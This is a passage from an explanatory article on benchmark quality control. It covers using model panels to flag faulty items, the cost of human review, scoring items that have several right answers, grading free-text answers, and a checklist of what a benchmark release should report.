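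If a builder automatically deletes items that the strongest models missed, those models' scores rise the most. Land and Bikel recommend using the results only to decide which items people should review. The builder also needs many models. Precision among Land and Bikel's top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which means 60,000 to 80,000 answers for a benchmark of 1,000 items. Collecting these answers is expensive before release, but the audit costs almost nothing once other people have published item-by-item results for their models.

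### Human review and its cost

People can also misread pictures, but their mistakes overlap less with those of language models and seem to overlap less with one another. In Kohli's three sets of questions, the models provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, and the human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their majority verdict was also the answer key.

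Reviewing only the flagged questions does not catch ambiguous ones that the judges missed, so the builder also needs to review a random sample of unflagged questions, following the audit procedure described earlier.

The table gives the cost for 1,000 items with 150 flags, assuming two people review each item, they disagree on a fifth of the items, and a third person settles those cases. The times per review are also assumptions, and a builder should replace them with times from a small trial.

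| Work | Images, 3 minutes per review | Videos, 10 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of 150 flagged items | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| Two reviews of 150 random unflagged items | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| A third review of 60 disputed items | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| **Total** | **33 hours** | **110 hours** |
| The same process for all 1,000 items | 110 hours | 367 hours |

The plan takes less than a third of the time needed to review everything. For a small image benchmark, though, a team may be able to spend 110 hours on a full review, which would avoid relying on the judge. A full review is less practical for long videos, because a reviewer may have to watch an hour of footage to rule out a single distractor.

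The random sample is mainly useful for estimating how many ambiguous items the judges missed. In the earlier audit example, 40 of the 850 unflagged items were ambiguous. A sample of 150 would contain about seven of them, leaving about 33 in the benchmark. If the reviewers found none in the sample, the builder could be fairly confident that less than about 2% of the unflagged items, or 17, were ambiguous.

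To find more of the missed items, the builder can also review items with suspicious answer patterns and items on which the panel disagreed. Fifty more image items would take another five hours, plus half an hour for disputes. The builder should keep these results separate from the random sample, because items chosen for looking suspicious would make the benchmark seem worse than it is.

### Accepting more than one answer

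The builder can keep an item with a confirmed co-correct distractor and give a point for either answer, instead of removing the distractor. A model that detects the oranges then no longer risks losing the point, and a perfect solver can score 100% again. The drawback is that a random guess on a four-option item is now right half the time instead of a quarter.

Another approach is to ask the model to select every correct option. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models this way on 1,604 text questions, each with at least two correct answers. The best model, o3, selected exactly the right set on only 41.8% of questions, although 87.5% of the options it chose were correct. Most models chose too few options. Telling three models how many answers were correct raised their average rate of exact matches from 33.0% to 54.0%. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests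 that the format partly measures how readily a model selects another option.

The Jaccard index is less harsh than all-or-nothing scoring because it gives partial credit. It divides the number of correctly chosen options by the number that are either chosen or correct. If both "a paper bag" and "a bag of oranges" are right and a model chooses only the first, it scores ½ instead of zero. If it chooses both and adds "a phone", it scores ⅔.

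This format requires a reliable decision about every option. *SATA-BENCH* had three annotators check each question in the final stage and dropped questions on which they could not agree. A builder who uses a judge to find the additional right answers would still face shared misses. If the judge overlooks the oranges, a model that correctly selects both options loses credit.

### Dropping the options

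A question without answer options has no distractors that could also be correct, but it can still have several good answers. For "What is the woman in the red coat holding?", a model might write "a paper bag", "some oranges" or "her shopping". The builder has to list the acceptable answers or ask something narrower, such as "What is the bag made of?"

A person or a program must then decide whether each written answer matches the list. A simple program can be too rigid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a GSM8K question with the answer 7 dollars, for which the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

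A language model can handle such differences in wording, but using one brings back the risk of shared errors. Goel and colleagues' judges, which marked written answers without a key, favoured models that resembled them. Giving the judge a list of accepted answers should help, because it then has to compare meanings instead of solving the question. But the list must be complete. If it contains only "a paper bag", a strict judge will mark "some oranges" wrong, and a lenient one may also accept wrong answers. People should check a sample of the marks, including answers that the judge rejected.

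### A release checklist

Whichever safeguards a builder uses, readers need enough information to look for shared errors themselves. A release should include the following:

1. The name and exact version of every judge, the full prompt, the threshold and the rule for combining votes. For visual items, this includes the image resolution and the number of video frames.
2. A list of any tested models that also wrote questions or acted as judges.
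3. Every removed or rewritten item in its original form, with the judge's reason and the human decision.
4. The number of flagged and unflagged items that people reviewed, what they found, and how often they agreed.
5. Each tested model's score before and after filtering.
6. The change in score for models from the judge's own family, next to the change for other models.

Benchmark developers can publish removed items even when the rest of the benchmark is secret, because those items no longer count towards anyone's score. Removed items can also help detect models that have trained on a benchmark. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely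 to them.

A third score, calculated after removing only the items that people confirmed as faulty, makes the scores before and after filtering more informative. In the earlier example, where filtering raised a model's score from 77.0% to 81.8%, this third score would be 78.7%, so only 1.7 points of the 4.8-point gain came from removing ambiguous items.

The family comparison subtracts the average gain of other models after filtering from the average gain of models in the judge's family. If the judge's family gains 4.8 points and the others gain 3.0, the family has an unexplained advantage of 1.8 points. Some of that may be chance, especially if the family has only two or three models. A difference near zero is only mildly reassuring, because models from different developers share many errors and the filter may have raised all their scores by the same amount.
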